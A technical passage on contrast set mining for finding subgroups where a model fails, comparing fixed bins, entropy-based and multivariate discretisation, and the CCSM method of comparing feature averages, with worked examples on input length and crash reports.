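Kralj Novak, Lavrač and colleagues (2009) ran into this problem with medical data in *CSM-SD*. They wanted to distinguish 125 patients whose stroke came from an embolism (a clot that had travelled to the brain) from 80 whose stroke came from a thrombosis (a clot that had formed in place). One contrast set combined a family history of stroke, smoking, no aspirin and a diastolic blood pressure below 112.5. It held for 28 of the embolism patients and 4 of the thrombosis patients, but the medical expert thought it practically described healthy people with a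 family history of stroke. The search had included only stroke patients. The results improved when the researchers compared each stroke type with all other patients, including 91 whose brain scans were normal.

The same can happen with model errors. Suppose the 200 failures are 120 invented answers and 80 refusals, and "question is short" holds for 36 of the invented answers (30%), 8 of the refusals (10%) and 480 of the successes (60%). Comparing only the two error types would associate short questions with invented answers. But the model fails on only 44 of the 524 short questions, or 8.4%, and short questions are less common among invented answers than among all other cases.

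Comparing the cases where two models agree with those where they disagree shows where the choice of model matters, but not which model is wrong. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, warns that the average failure rate limits how much models can disagree. If two models each fail on 5% of a subgroup, their pass-or-fail results can differ on at most 10% of it, but if each fails on 50%, their results can differ on all of it. Disagreement may therefore be concentrated in a subgroup only because its questions are of medium difficulty.

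Comparing the two error rates within each subgroup can be more informative. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* does this for two models that predict income from census records. Among people without a PhD who had capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time, while gradient boosting, a more flexible method, was wrong 3% of the time. About two-thirds of these people had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole population, so the simpler model did badly on a group whose incomes were unusual.

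### Turning a graded score into pass or fail

Many evaluations score each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. Contrast set mining needs groups, so the analyst has to discretise the scores by choosing a cut-off. Suppose the pass mark is 85. A subgroup in which every answer scores 84 has a failure rate of 100%, while one in which half the answers score 0 and half score 90 has a failure rate of 50%. The second subgroup has the lower failure rate even though its average score is 45, compared with 84 for the first.

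*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, shows how much this can matter. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part of the marking scheme. Among 19 combinations of agent software and model, Qwen Code with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranked 17th by average score but 8th by pass rate. Overall, the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. Changing the cut-off had little effect on the pass-rate ranking until the cut-off reached 95%, where only 7.4% of runs passed. These comparisons use results from the whole test. A subgroup contains fewer cases, so its failure rate could be more sensitive to the cut-off.

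*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) identifies changes that a single cut-off can never detect. If every score moves twice as far from a cut-off of 85, 80 becomes 75 and 90 becomes 95, but every answer keeps its pass or fail grade, so the groups and their contrast sets stay the same. Cole constructed 14 such changes in a language model's scores for answers to mathematics and science questions. All 14 were undetectable with two grades but detectable with three. An analyst could therefore use three groups, such as failed, partly correct and correct, though this requires more comparisons.

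An analyst can also keep the original scores. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a problematic subgroup as one whose average loss, a numerical measure of error, exceeds the overall average by a set amount. Atzmueller adapts the family of scores above by replacing the two error rates with averages. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the average is the error rate and the formulas are identical. However, an average is a poor summary if a few extreme losses dominate it. When the outcome is already binary, such as whether a program passes its tests, recording only pass or fail loses no information.

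### When another feature explains the contrast

A contrast set describes an association, so the features in it need not cause the errors. In the stroke data, 40% of embolism patients took medicines for both high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, compared with 14% of the other patients. Kralj Novak and colleagues point out that these medicines don't cause strokes. Patients take them for cardiovascular disease, which is associated with embolism.

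Input length can mislead in the same way if long inputs come from a harder mix of topics. The following breakdown fits the totals of the 1,000-question example exactly:

| | Length above 40 and at most 60 | Any other length |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 119 errors in 175 (68%) | 51 errors in 75 (68%) |
| Other topics | 1 error in 25 (4%) | 29 errors in 725 (4%) |
| All topics | 120 errors in 200 (60%) | 80 errors in 800 (10%) |

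Within each topic, the error rate does not depend on length. The length range has a high error rate because 175 of its 200 questions are about law, compared with 75 of the other 800. The range is still a failure region, and an analyst could use it to decide which answers a human should check. But shortening the questions would not reduce errors, and the range would no longer have a high error rate if future questions of that length covered other topics.

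The search gives only partial protection. "Topic is law" has a support difference of 75 points, so it would rank above the length range, which has a difference of 50. Adding the length range to "topic is law" leaves the error rate at 68%, so a check that each extra condition improves the result would reject the combination. The check would not reject the length range on its own, because there is no shorter condition to compare it with. If nobody recorded the topic, the data would contain no sign of the real explanation.

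A combination of properties can also have a high error rate because of just one of them. Repantis and colleagues confirmed higher error rates for five properties, all of which included a long chain of lookups. Questions with both a long chain and flattened tables had an error rate of 57.5%, compared with 29.2% for the rest. The rate for all long chains was 65%, so this difference is not evidence of a weakness with flattened tables.

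The basic remedy is to compare cases that are alike in the other feature. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that coding agents scored lower on tasks that required more dependent repairs, meaning repairs that build on one another. Those tasks also had longer contexts, but among runs with similar context lengths, scores still tended to fall as the number of dependent repairs grew, so length alone could not explain the decline. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compared questions within the same task and found that going from a fairly short to a fairly long input lowered scores by 0.9 percentage points more when the evidence was spread widely. Even after such a comparison, the effect of length may therefore depend on another feature.

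Some methods build this check into the search. Atzmueller describes causal subgroup analysis, which tests whether a condition is still associated with the outcome once other conditions are held fixed. This analysis should drop length in the example above. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* subtracts a penalty if other features still influence the outcome within a subgroup. On partly simulated data about treatment effects, the estimation error was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it. Both methods depend on the data including the features that matter.

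In other cases the direction of cause and effect is unclear. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that language models' incorrect answers were longer than their correct ones. Hard questions may lead a model to write more, or writing more may introduce errors. The same process produces both the answer's length and the error, so a contrast set that includes length is harder to interpret than one that uses only features of the question.

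An experiment can separate length from topic by changing the length of the same question. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) added irrelevant material to problems in mathematics, question answering and coding. Five models' performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when the researchers replaced the extra material with blank space, or masked it so the models could attend only to the relevant text.

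*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that masking does not isolate the effect of length, because masking leaves long positional gaps that a model never encounters in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, masking the added text reduced accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not reduce it. However, visible blank space reduced one small model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, whereas ordinary filler text of the same length reduced it only to 57.5%.

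## What discretisation means, and what fixed bins lose

STUCCO can't search for a range of input lengths until someone has divided length into intervals. Discretisation replaces a continuous feature with a finite set of intervals, often called bins. *A Survey of Discretization Techniques* (García, Luengo and colleagues, 2013) defines it by the cut points between intervals, of which there are m − 1 when m intervals cover the feature's whole range without overlapping. A program can then treat each interval as a named value, like a topic.

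### Three meanings of "without discretisation"

Several researchers have offered methods that handle continuous features "without discretisation". The phrase can make any of three claims:

- Nobody fixes bins before the search.
- The method uses no cut points at any stage.
- The result contains no interval.

A method that never uses a cut point satisfies all three, but a method can also satisfy only one of the other two. Suppose a program divides length into ten bins, tests whether the error rate differs between them, and reports only that length matters. The result contains no interval, but the program fixed nine cut points in advance.

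Kralj Novak and colleagues use "without discretization" in a narrow sense. They describe the method in Simeon and Hilderman's *Exploratory Quantitative Contrast Set Mining* (2007) as working "without discretization in the preprocessing phase", but also say that it divides features into bins of roughly equal width. Simeon and Hilderman subtitled their paper "A Discretization Approach". *Debugging Crashes using Continuous Contrast Set Mining* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses no cut points and compares the averages of whole features in crash reports from Facebook's apps. Qian, Yu and colleagues call this the first direct application of contrast mining to continuous data, but *DisCoSet* (Al Aghbari and Junejo, 2015) had already described an algorithm that finds contrast sets "without resorting to discretization". Its contrast sets are small sets of features that best distinguish one class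 from the others.

A condition such as "length is above 40" always contains a cut point, whatever method produced it, because we must be able to tell whether a new question satisfies the condition. In *For real*, Meeng and Knobbe (2020) compare ways to handle numeric features in subgroup discovery. They argue that a clear description of a subgroup needs clear boundaries, so the remaining question is when to draw them. A method can therefore do without fixed bins and still report cut points that it chose during the search. A method that uses no cut points at all can report that length matters, but not a range of lengths in which the model fails.

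García and colleagues mention fuzzy discretisation, in which a case belongs to an interval to some degree, so a text of 41 thousand tokens might count as partly short and partly medium. An analyst who wants a human to check all medium-length questions would still have to decide how high that degree must be for a question to count as medium.

### Common ways to set bins

*Equal-width binning* gives every interval the same width. Four bins between 0 and 100 thousand tokens have cut points at 25, 50 and 75 thousand. *Equal-frequency binning* gives every interval about the same number of cases. In Meeng and Knobbe's example, 13 people are sorted by height and split after the fourth and eighth person, at 170 and 179 centimetres, which makes three bins of four, four and five people.

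Both methods give the same bins in the 1,000-question example because lengths are spread evenly, but they can differ greatly on skewed data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are shorter than 10 thousand tokens and the other 100 are between 10 and 100 thousand. With ten equal-width bins, the first contains 900 inputs. With ten equal-frequency bins, nine cover lengths below 10 thousand tokens and one covers everything longer, so a weak spot between 40 and 60 thousand tokens would share its bin with all the other long inputs.

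Neither method takes the errors into account. *Entropy-based binning* does, by looking for cut points that separate failures from successes. Entropy measures how mixed a set of cases is. If p is the share of failures,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if all cases have the same outcome and 1 if exactly half of them are failures. For each possible cut point, the method averages the entropy on the two sides, weighting each side by its number of cases. It keeps the cut point with the lowest average, then repeats the process on each side.

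The entropy of all 1,000 questions is 0.722. A cut at 50 doesn't change it, because the model fails on 20% of the questions on each side. A cut at either 40 or 60 lowers it to 0.690, the lowest any single cut can reach. If the method cuts at 40 and then divides the longer questions at 60, it isolates the failure region exactly.

The method also needs a stopping rule. A widely used one, which Usama Fayyad and Keki Irani published in 1993, accepts a cut only if it lowers the entropy by more than a threshold, which is higher when there are fewer cases. The cut at 40 lowers the entropy by 0.032. With 1,000 questions the threshold is 0.014, so the rule accepts the cut. With 300 questions in the same proportions the threshold is 0.041, so the rule rejects the cut and the method stops before it can add a second cut at 60. The evidence for the region between 40 and 60 would still be strong, since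 the model would fail on 36 of the 60 questions inside it and 24 of the 240 outside, for a chi-square of 75. The method misses the region because it evaluates one cut at a time, and no single cut can isolate a region in the middle of the range.

If the rule accepts no cut, the whole feature becomes one bin. *Using Discretization for Extending the Set of Predictive Features* (2018) points out that this effectively removes the feature from the data. An analyst who sees no contrast sets involving length should therefore check whether length was split.

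Using the errors to place the bins doesn't guarantee better subgroups. In *On Subgroup Discovery in Numerical Domains*, Grosskreutz and Rüping (2009) showed that replacing numeric features with named intervals can make a search miss the best subgroups. According to Meeng and Knobbe, Grosskreutz and Rüping explained why this typically happens with entropy-based bins and found that equal-frequency bins did better overall.

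### Binning methods made for contrast sets

All the methods so far divide one feature at a time, and at most they also consider the outcome. Bay (2001), in *Multivariate Discretization for Set Mining*, argued that this can destroy patterns that involve several features. Consider a different set of 1,000 questions, in which the model struggles with long legal texts and with short texts on other topics:

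| | Length at most 50 | Length above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 errors in 250 (4%) | 90 errors in 250 (36%) |
| Other topics | 90 errors in 250 (36%) | 10 errors in 250 (4%) |
| All topics | 100 errors in 500 (20%) | 100 errors in 500 (20%) |

Suppose half the questions at every length are about law, and the error rate is constant within each of the four combinations. The overall error rate is then 20% at every length, so no cut on length lowers the entropy. Entropy-based binning would not split length, and the search could not find "topic is law and length is above 50", although the model fails on 36% of those questions.

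Bay's algorithm starts with many small intervals and merges neighbours only if their cases have similar joint distributions, meaning that all the variables occur in similar combinations in both. In the table, the relationship between topic and outcome differs between questions just below 50 and those just above it, so the algorithm keeps the boundary at 50 and removes the others.

García and colleagues class Bay's method as unsupervised, meaning that it gives the outcome no special role. To find failure regions, an analyst would therefore have to include the outcome among the variables. The method may also keep boundaries unrelated to errors. For instance, if most questions above 70 thousand tokens were about medicine, the method could keep a boundary there even if the model failed equally often on both sides.

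In the main example, the failure region runs from 40 to 60. Starting from ten equal bins, Bay's rule would merge them into three intervals, up to 40, 40 to 60, and above 60, which recovers the region exactly. Starting from four equal bins, it would merge the two middle ones into an interval from 25 to 75, with an error rate of 30%. Because merging can't move cut points, the starting bins must be narrow enough to have cut points near the region's edges.

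Bay reports that in experiments the approach was feasible, preserved hidden patterns and produced meaningful intervals. However, few researchers adopted it. When Kralj Novak and colleagues surveyed the field in 2009, they found only one later use in contrast set mining, by Lin and Keogh, who extended contrast set mining to time series and multimedia data.

In *Interestingness-Based Interval Merger for Numeric Association Rules*, Wang, Tay and Liu also merge neighbouring intervals from the bottom up, but they choose the merges that make the resulting rules most interesting. This ties the intervals more closely to the analyst's goal than comparing all variables does.

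Simeon and Hilderman's 2007 method is simpler. It divides each continuous feature into intervals of about the width the analyst specifies. It compares two groups, and each result can include up to two continuous features. In the 1,000-question example, bins 20 thousand tokens wide would match the failure region exactly, but bins 25 thousand tokens wide would blur it. The analyst could not know in advance which width to choose.

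In *COSINE*, Simeon and Hilderman (2011) present a later algorithm for both categorical and continuous data, with a discretisation technique they describe as "akin to simple binning". They report that the algorithm was more efficient than two earlier ones and better at filtering out uninteresting contrast sets. In a doctoral thesis, *Discovering Group Differences from Qualitative and Quantitative Attributes Using Contrast Set Mining*, Simeon reports that COSINE found more interesting contrast sets than STUCCO and CIGAR. The algorithms also differ in how they search, so these comparisons don't show whether the binning itself was an improvement.

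### The failure region under different bins

The next table shows the main example with lengths divided into different numbers of equal bins. The true region, from 40 to 60, has an error rate of 60% and a support difference of 50 percentage points.

| Number of bins | Questions per bin | Highest error rate in any bin | Support difference for that bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 20% | 0 points |
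| 3 | about 333 | 40% | 41.7 points |
| 4 | 250 | 30% | 15.6 points |
| 5 | 200 | 60% | 50 points |
| 10 | 100 | 60% | 25 points |
| 100 | 10 | 60% | 2.5 points |

With two bins, the region can't be detected. The cut at 50 splits it in half, so each bin contains 100 questions from the region, with 60 errors, and 400 other questions, with 40 errors. Both bins have an error rate of 20%, and each contains half of the failures and half of the successes. An analyst would conclude that length has nothing to do with the errors. Cutting every feature at its median, as Repantis and colleagues did in their audits of benchmarks, gives the same result.

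With four bins, the error rates are 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The analyst can see that the model does worse on medium lengths, but the error rate looks half as high as it really is, because 300 of the 500 questions in the two middle bins lie outside the region. Three bins do better than four because no cut point falls inside the region. Five bins match the region exactly, but only because it happens to begin and end at multiples of 20.

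Ten bins also have cut points at 40 and 60, but another at 50 splits the region. The bins from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 60 each have an error rate of 60% and a support difference of 25 points. If the analyst required a difference of 30 points, the search would discard both, although the whole region has a difference of 50. Adding conditions can't recover the region, because no question is in both bins, so joining them with "and" produces an empty subgroup. The search can find the whole region only if it is allowed to merge neighbouring bins.

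Merging neighbouring bins doesn't fix boundaries that are in the wrong place. Suppose the region ran from 45 to 65 thousand tokens instead, with the same error rates inside and outside. With ten bins, the best run of neighbouring bins would go from 40 to 70 thousand. It would include all 120 errors from the region, but also 100 questions from outside it. Its error rate would be 43% and its support difference 43.75 points. An analyst who tested new questions of 42 thousand tokens, expecting to find a weakness, would see an error rate of only 10%.

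### Order, numbers of candidates and small bins

A search can merge neighbouring bins only if it has the order of the bins. Meeng and Knobbe point out that replacing numbers with names such as "low", "medium" and "high" discards this order. Losing the order also limits the size of the subgroups. With B equal-frequency bins, a condition on one feature can cover only about 1/B of the cases, so a region that contains 20% of the cases can't fit into one of ten bins.

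Meeng and Knobbe describe a way to keep the order of the bins. The program turns the nine cut points between ten bins into nine yes-or-no features, such as "length is at most 40" and "length is at most 60", instead of giving each bin a name. A question that meets the second condition but not the first lies in the failure region. The cut points are still fixed in advance, but the search can combine them into subgroups of different sizes.

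Using more bins or merging neighbouring ones enlarges the search. Ten bins contain 55 different runs of neighbours, including single bins and the full range. A hundred bins contain 5,050 runs, and giving each question its own bin produces the same 500,500 runs as the full data. These numbers multiply across features. Five continuous features with ten bins each allow 161,050 conjunctions if every condition must use a single bin, and about 503 million if neighbours may be merged. Qian and colleagues object to bins partly because the number of candidates grows quickly even without merging.

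Using many narrow bins without merging them creates a different problem, because each bin contains too few questions to test reliably. With 100 bins, each contains ten questions, and the model fails on six of the ten in every bin inside the region. The expected number of failures per bin is only two, so STUCCO's rule on small counts would remove every bin before testing it. In this example, the rule does so whenever there are more than 40 equal bins. Without the rule, a bin with six failures would have a chi-square of 10.1 and a p-value of about 0.0015. STUCCO's correction for 100 candidates requires a p-value below 0.00025 if α is 0.05, so the search would still miss a region that contains 120 of the model's 200 errors.

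Fixed bins may also fit a subgroup poorly, even if they suit the full data. In Meeng and Knobbe's height example, the cuts at 170 and 179 centimetres divide the six women into groups of three, two and one, while cuts chosen from the women's own heights, at 169 and 171, divide them into three pairs. In an evaluation, most legal texts might fall into the top two length bins, so a search within "topic is law" would have hardly any useful cut points. *A Framework for Finding Patterns in Mixed and Streaming Data* calls dividing each feature exactly once "global discretisation". It argues for a local approach, which can divide the same feature differently depending on the outcome a rule predicts, and so capture different relationships between variables.

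The choice of bins can also change which combinations of features a search finds in real data. *Discovering Interactions Using Covariate Informed Random Partition Models* (2018) includes a study of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. Its method looks for measurements that may interact by using association rules, which need categorical data. The main analysis divided each continuous measurement into two groups of equal size. With three groups, the method found a possible interaction between a triglyceride level in week 8 and another measurement in week 7 that it had not found with two. An analyst who tried only one division would not have seen this difference, though it doesn't show which set of interactions is right.

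### When fixed bins are the better choice

Fixed bins are fast because a program can divide the data once and then count named values. Meeng and Knobbe note that many efficient subgroup discovery algorithms depend on this. Losing detail doesn't always make the results worse. *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* reports that binning all continuous features before training C4.5, a decision tree program, improved accuracy on eight tasks and reduced it on twelve. But bins that are good enough for prediction may still put the edges of a failure region in the wrong place.

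Bins can also make results easier to understand. Hussain, Liu and colleagues argue in *Discretization* that intervals are closer than exact numbers to the way people express knowledge, and that rules built from them are usually shorter. Boley and Kariryaa argue that when an analyst explores data interactively, the bins should be simple, self-explanatory and the same from one result to the next, so that the analyst has less to keep in mind. Fixed bins would also help someone comparing two versions of a model. If a search finds a weakness from 38 to 57 thousand tokens in one version and from 44 to 63 thousand in the other, it is hard to tell whether the weakness has changed or only the cut points.

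Some cut points can be justified by how the system works. If a system cuts off every input at 32 thousand tokens, longer texts lose part of their content, so 32 thousand is a sensible cut point regardless of where the errors fall. A search that sets its own cut points might put the boundary at 30.7 thousand because of a few chance errors just below the limit.

Fixed bins have a statistical advantage because the analyst can choose them without looking at the errors. If the analyst chose ten bins in advance and tests each one, a Bonferroni correction divides α by 10. If the search can pick any consecutive run of questions sorted by length, the correction divides α by 500,500. This is stricter than necessary because many of the runs overlap almost completely, but the search still has far more chances to find a range that looks bad by luck.

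Fixed bins have this advantage only if they were chosen without using the errors. Entropy-based bins can stay fixed throughout a search, but their cut points depend on where the failures were. Testing them on the same cases as if the analyst had chosen them in advance overstates the evidence. Equal-width and equal-frequency bins avoid this problem, unless the analyst tries several numbers of bins and reports only the most striking result.

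## Contrasting whole features without cut points

An analyst can avoid choosing bins by comparing a whole feature between groups, for example by checking whether failures have longer inputs than successes on average. Continuous contrast set mining (CCSM), which Qian and colleagues developed for crash reports at Facebook, keeps the structure of STUCCO's search but compares averages instead of counting the cases that satisfy a condition.

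### The crash reports behind the method

*Automatically Analyzing Groups of Crashes for Finding Correlations* (Castelluccio, Sansone and colleagues, 2017) had already applied a slightly modified STUCCO to crashes of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, received about 300,000 crash reports a day, typically with more than a hundred fields each. Software grouped the reports by the function in which the crash occurred, and the algorithm then looked for properties that were unusually common in a group, such as an operating system or a graphics card. Like STUCCO, it needed features with a limited set of values.

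Qian and colleagues were interested in crashes that occur when an iPhone runs out of memory. The operating system then stops the app before it can record which code was running, so developers have to rely on other evidence, such as the log of screens that the user visited. Qian and colleagues split each log into steps from one screen to the next and gave each step a weight:

weight = (number of times the step occurs in the log) × (rarity of the step across all logs)

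In their example, a user goes from Feed to Photos twice and from Photos to Fundraiser once. The first step is so common that each occurrence counts for only 0.01, which gives it a weight of 0.02, while the rare second step has a weight of 9.85. Every step that occurs in the data becomes a feature, so there are thousands of features.

Binning greatly increases the number of combinations to test. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, but splitting each feature into ten bins produces 49,950,000 pairs of conditions. Qian and colleagues also argue that separate bins can be hard to interpret. If a search reports the ranges 0–0.5, 2–2.5 and 5–5.5 but nothing between them, the result may reflect the choice of cut points more than any pattern in the data.

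They add that bins lose information, especially when a feature is skewed. Most weights in their data are zero, so bins could hide a smaller cluster around 5. But an average can lose more information than bins. An average weight of 1 could mean that every log has a weight of 1, or that a fifth of the logs have a weight of 5 and the rest have 0. Even a few bins would distinguish these cases.

### How CCSM tests a feature

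CCSM keeps STUCCO's two requirements, statistical significance and a minimum difference, but applies them to averages.

For the first requirement, CCSM replaces the chi-square test with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). This starts from the assumption that the feature has the same average in every group, and compares the variation between group averages with the variation inside the groups:

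F = [sum of n_g × (x̄_g − x̄)² / (k − 1)] / [sum of (n_g − 1) × s_g² / (N − k)]

Here group g has n_g cases, with average x̄_g and standard deviation s_g. The k groups have N cases in total, with overall average x̄. A large F is evidence that at least two groups have different averages. CCSM also applies a Bonferroni correction, as STUCCO does.

The second requirement is that two group averages differ by more than a threshold δ, which the analyst sets. In STUCCO, δ is in percentage points, so it means the same for every condition, but in CCSM it is in the units of the feature. If δ is 5 and length is measured in thousands of tokens, the average lengths must differ by more than 5,000 tokens, but the averages of a difficulty score that runs from 0 to 1 could never differ by enough. Qian and colleagues leave separate thresholds for different features to future work.

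The same problem affects the navigation steps. Each step has one rarity value for the whole data set, so the difference in average weight between groups is just the difference in how often their users took the step, multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't change F, but it can change whether the difference passes δ. If δ were 0.5, users in one group would have to take the step from Feed to Photos 50 more times on average than users in another, but for the step from Photos to Fundraiser, a difference of about 0.05 times would be enough.

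### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

CCSM ranks the features that pass by *Cohen's d*, a standard measure of effect size. It is the difference between two averages, divided by the pooled standard deviation s:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

A d of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. Qian and colleagues call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They rank the highest positive values first because they were looking for steps that were more frequent in a group of crashes. For model errors, it is better to rank by the absolute value of d. Otherwise a weakness on short inputs, which gives failures a lower average length, would end up at the bottom of the list.

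Categorical features still go through STUCCO, so the two kinds of result need a common scale. For a condition with support p₁ inside a group and p₂ outside it, Qian and colleagues use *Cohen's h*:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

They adopted h because an earlier score favoured rare conditions. That score was the percentage by which a condition's support in the group exceeded its support in all cases. The three subgroups compared earlier show how much the choice matters:

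| Condition | Support among failures | Support among successes | Support difference | Percentage increase | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length above 40 and at most 60 | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 200% | 1.13 |
| Question contains a number | 60% | 47.5% | 12.5 points | 20% | 0.25 |
| Question asks for a drug dose | 4.5% | 0.125% | 4.4 points | 350% | 0.36 |

The ten dose questions rank first by percentage increase, second by h and last by support difference. An analyst who finds that support difference ranks small, severe weaknesses too low could therefore try h.

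Qian and colleagues explain the formula by saying that the variance of a proportion is small near 50% and large near 0% or 100%, but the opposite is true. The formula still makes the variance about the same for all proportions, as they intended.

CCSM reports a confidence interval with each effect size. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a d of 0.5 with an interval from 0.48 to 0.52 is clearly a medium effect, but if the interval ran from 0.19 to 0.81, the true effect could be small or large. They also calculate an interval for the difference in the feature's own units, using Welch's method for averages, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and Wilson's method for percentages. They correct these intervals for up to 20 results per group. But the search picks those results from many more candidates, partly because their effects look large, so the intervals can still be too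 optimistic.

Facebook still used some bins. Qian and colleagues illustrate the new score with a ranking that includes a range of 0 to 150,000 milliseconds since the app started. This range covered 21.4% of the crashes in one group, compared with an expected 8.1%.

### What a combination of features means

A conjunction such as "topic is law and length is above 40" is either true or false for each question. A set of whole features, such as length and difficulty, has no truth value, so ANOVA needs a single number for each question that represents both features. Qian and colleagues say that a contrast set can contain several continuous features, but they give no general rule for calculating this number.

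The problem has a natural solution for navigation logs. In Facebook's *CCSM*, a post on the company's engineering blog, the candidates are sequences of steps, and a longer sequence has its own weight, based on how often it occurs. For example, the set {Feed → Photos, Photos → Friends} has one average score for users who had a crash and another for users who didn't.

Length and difficulty do not form a sequence whose occurrences we can count. An analyst could add them, multiply them or take the smaller of the two, but these choices can lead to different conclusions. Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, every failure has a value of 0.5 on both, and every success has 0 on one and 1 on the other. The sum is 1 in every case and shows no difference between the groups, but the product separates them perfectly because it is 0.25 for every failure and 0 for every success.

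The search can also miss features that matter only in combination, because it builds longer candidates only from those that have already passed both requirements. It also handles categorical and continuous features separately. In the earlier example of a model that does poorly on long legal texts and on short texts about other topics, CCSM would not find either weakness unless the analyst ran it on each topic separately.

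### The evidence for speed and usefulness

Qian and colleagues tested CCSM on out-of-memory crashes from Facebook's iOS app, collecting about 60,000 crashes a day from 10 to 16 September 2019. They compared it with STUCCO, for which they divided each feature into either 3 or 10 equal-width bins, and ran each method on samples of about 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 crashes. On the largest samples, CCSM produced an average of 1,120 contrast sets in 458 seconds. They report that CCSM was on average 10 times faster than STUCCO with 3 bins and 40 times faster than with 10.

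The 40-fold speedup is hard to reconcile with the time limit. The researchers stopped any run after 3,600 seconds, only about 8 times CCSM's 458 seconds. With 10 bins, runs on 60,000 crashes always reached the limit, so the experiment can't show how long they would have taken. A 40-fold speedup at that size would mean a run of about five hours. An average of 40 is possible if the ratio was much higher on the smaller samples, but the paper presents the figure as a result for 60,000 crashes. Facebook's blog post describes CCSM as over 40 times faster "even with very few bins", but the paper reports a factor of 10 for three bins.

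CCSM was probably still much faster than this baseline, because it tests each feature once instead of once per bin. However, the baseline was weak, because equal-width bins put almost all logs into the lowest bin when most users never took a step. The evaluation did not include the simpler condition "the log contains this step", which needs no bins.

Qian and colleagues didn't compare CCSM with any method that chooses cut points during the search. They argue that decision trees lack significance tests and depend on the order of their splits, but report no measurements. *Contrast Trees and Distribution Boosting* (2019), which appeared at about the same time, uses trees to look for regions where a model's errors are unusually frequent. In a test on census data, a model that predicted income was wrong in 13% of cases. The tree divided the cases into ten regions. The region with the lowest error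 rate contained 43% of the cases, and the model was wrong in 2.7% of them. CCSM could not produce this kind of result because it doesn't divide the cases into regions.

Qian and colleagues assessed usefulness on 24 closed high-priority crash investigations. They compared the 32 highest-scoring contrast sets with the developers' discussions and code changes, and labelled 12 as directly useful and 2 as unhelpful. The other 18 were compatible with the eventual explanation but not enough to identify the cause. Because the researchers did the labelling themselves and already knew the solutions, this is weak evidence that the results would help someone who doesn't yet know the cause. The evaluation also doesn't show what CCSM adds to STUCCO, because there are no separate figures for the continuous features.

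One case supports CCSM in particular. For a group of out-of-memory crashes, steps to and from a comment-related screen ranked in the top five results on several days, and engineers confirmed that the fix involved those steps. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may reflect selection bias, since authors are more likely to report successes.

Two of the CCSM researchers soon returned to bins. *Scalable Statistical Root Cause Analysis on App Telemetry* (Murali, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Minesweeper, a Facebook tool that looks for sequences of events, not necessarily consecutive, that are more common before a crash. Minesweeper divides continuous measurements, such as memory use, into bins before the search. Murali and colleagues tried several ways to do this and found that most gave similar and meaningful results. The exception was equal-width binning, which ignores how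 the values are distributed and was the only type of binning that the evaluation of CCSM had used for comparison.

### What a comparison of averages can miss

In the 1,000-question example, failures and successes both average 50 thousand tokens in length, because the failure region, from 40 to 60 thousand tokens, is exactly in the middle of the range. F and d are therefore both 0, and CCSM finds nothing, even though the model fails on 60% of the questions in the region and 10% of the others.

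The two groups do differ in spread. The standard deviation of length is about 21 thousand tokens for failures and 31 thousand for successes, but CCSM doesn't test for such differences. When groups have unequal spreads, Qian and colleagues suggest replacing ANOVA with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses ranks instead of values. That would not help here, because failures and successes also have the same average rank.

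CCSM can miss the region even if it isn't exactly in the middle. If the region ran from 45 to 65 thousand tokens, with the error rates inside and outside it unchanged, the average lengths would be 52.5 thousand for failures and 49.4 thousand for successes. This gives a d of 0.11 and a p-value of about 0.17, so the difference would not be significant even without a correction for multiple tests.

CCSM works much better if the error rate changes in one direction. Suppose it rises steadily from 0% for the shortest inputs to 40% for the longest, so that the overall rate is still 20%. The average length is then 66.7 thousand tokens for failures and 45.8 thousand for successes. The pooled standard deviation is 27.6 thousand, so d is about 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.91. For two groups, F follows from d:

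F = d² × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

With 200 failures and 800 successes, F is about 91, far larger than chance would produce. The analyst learns that failures tend to have longer inputs, but not the length at which the model becomes unreliable.

An error rate of 6.7% for all inputs up to 50 thousand tokens and 33.3% for all longer ones would give the same averages, standard deviations, d and F as the steady rise. The sudden jump would give an analyst good reason to treat inputs above 50 thousand tokens differently, but the steady rise has no obvious cut point.

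Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method's usefulness depends on whether averages or ranges are more informative for the features being compared. Averages make sense for their navigation steps, because taking a step more often could plausibly use more memory. For input length, a range may be more informative, because a model might handle short texts well and have a special procedure for very long ones, but fail on those in between.

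### Comparing whole distributions

A test that compares entire distributions can detect a region in the middle of the range. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard one. For every length x, it calculates the share of each group with inputs of at most x, and takes the difference:

gap(x) = support("length is at most x", failures) − support("length is at most x", successes)

The test statistic D is the largest gap, ignoring sign. In the main example, 20% of failures and 45% of successes have inputs of at most 40 thousand tokens, a gap of −25 points. At 60 thousand tokens, the shares are 80% and 55%, a gap of +25 points. D is therefore 0.25, and a value this large would occur by chance about 4 times in a billion.

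| Error pattern | Average length, failures | Average length, successes | Cohen's d | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% between 40 and 60, 10% elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
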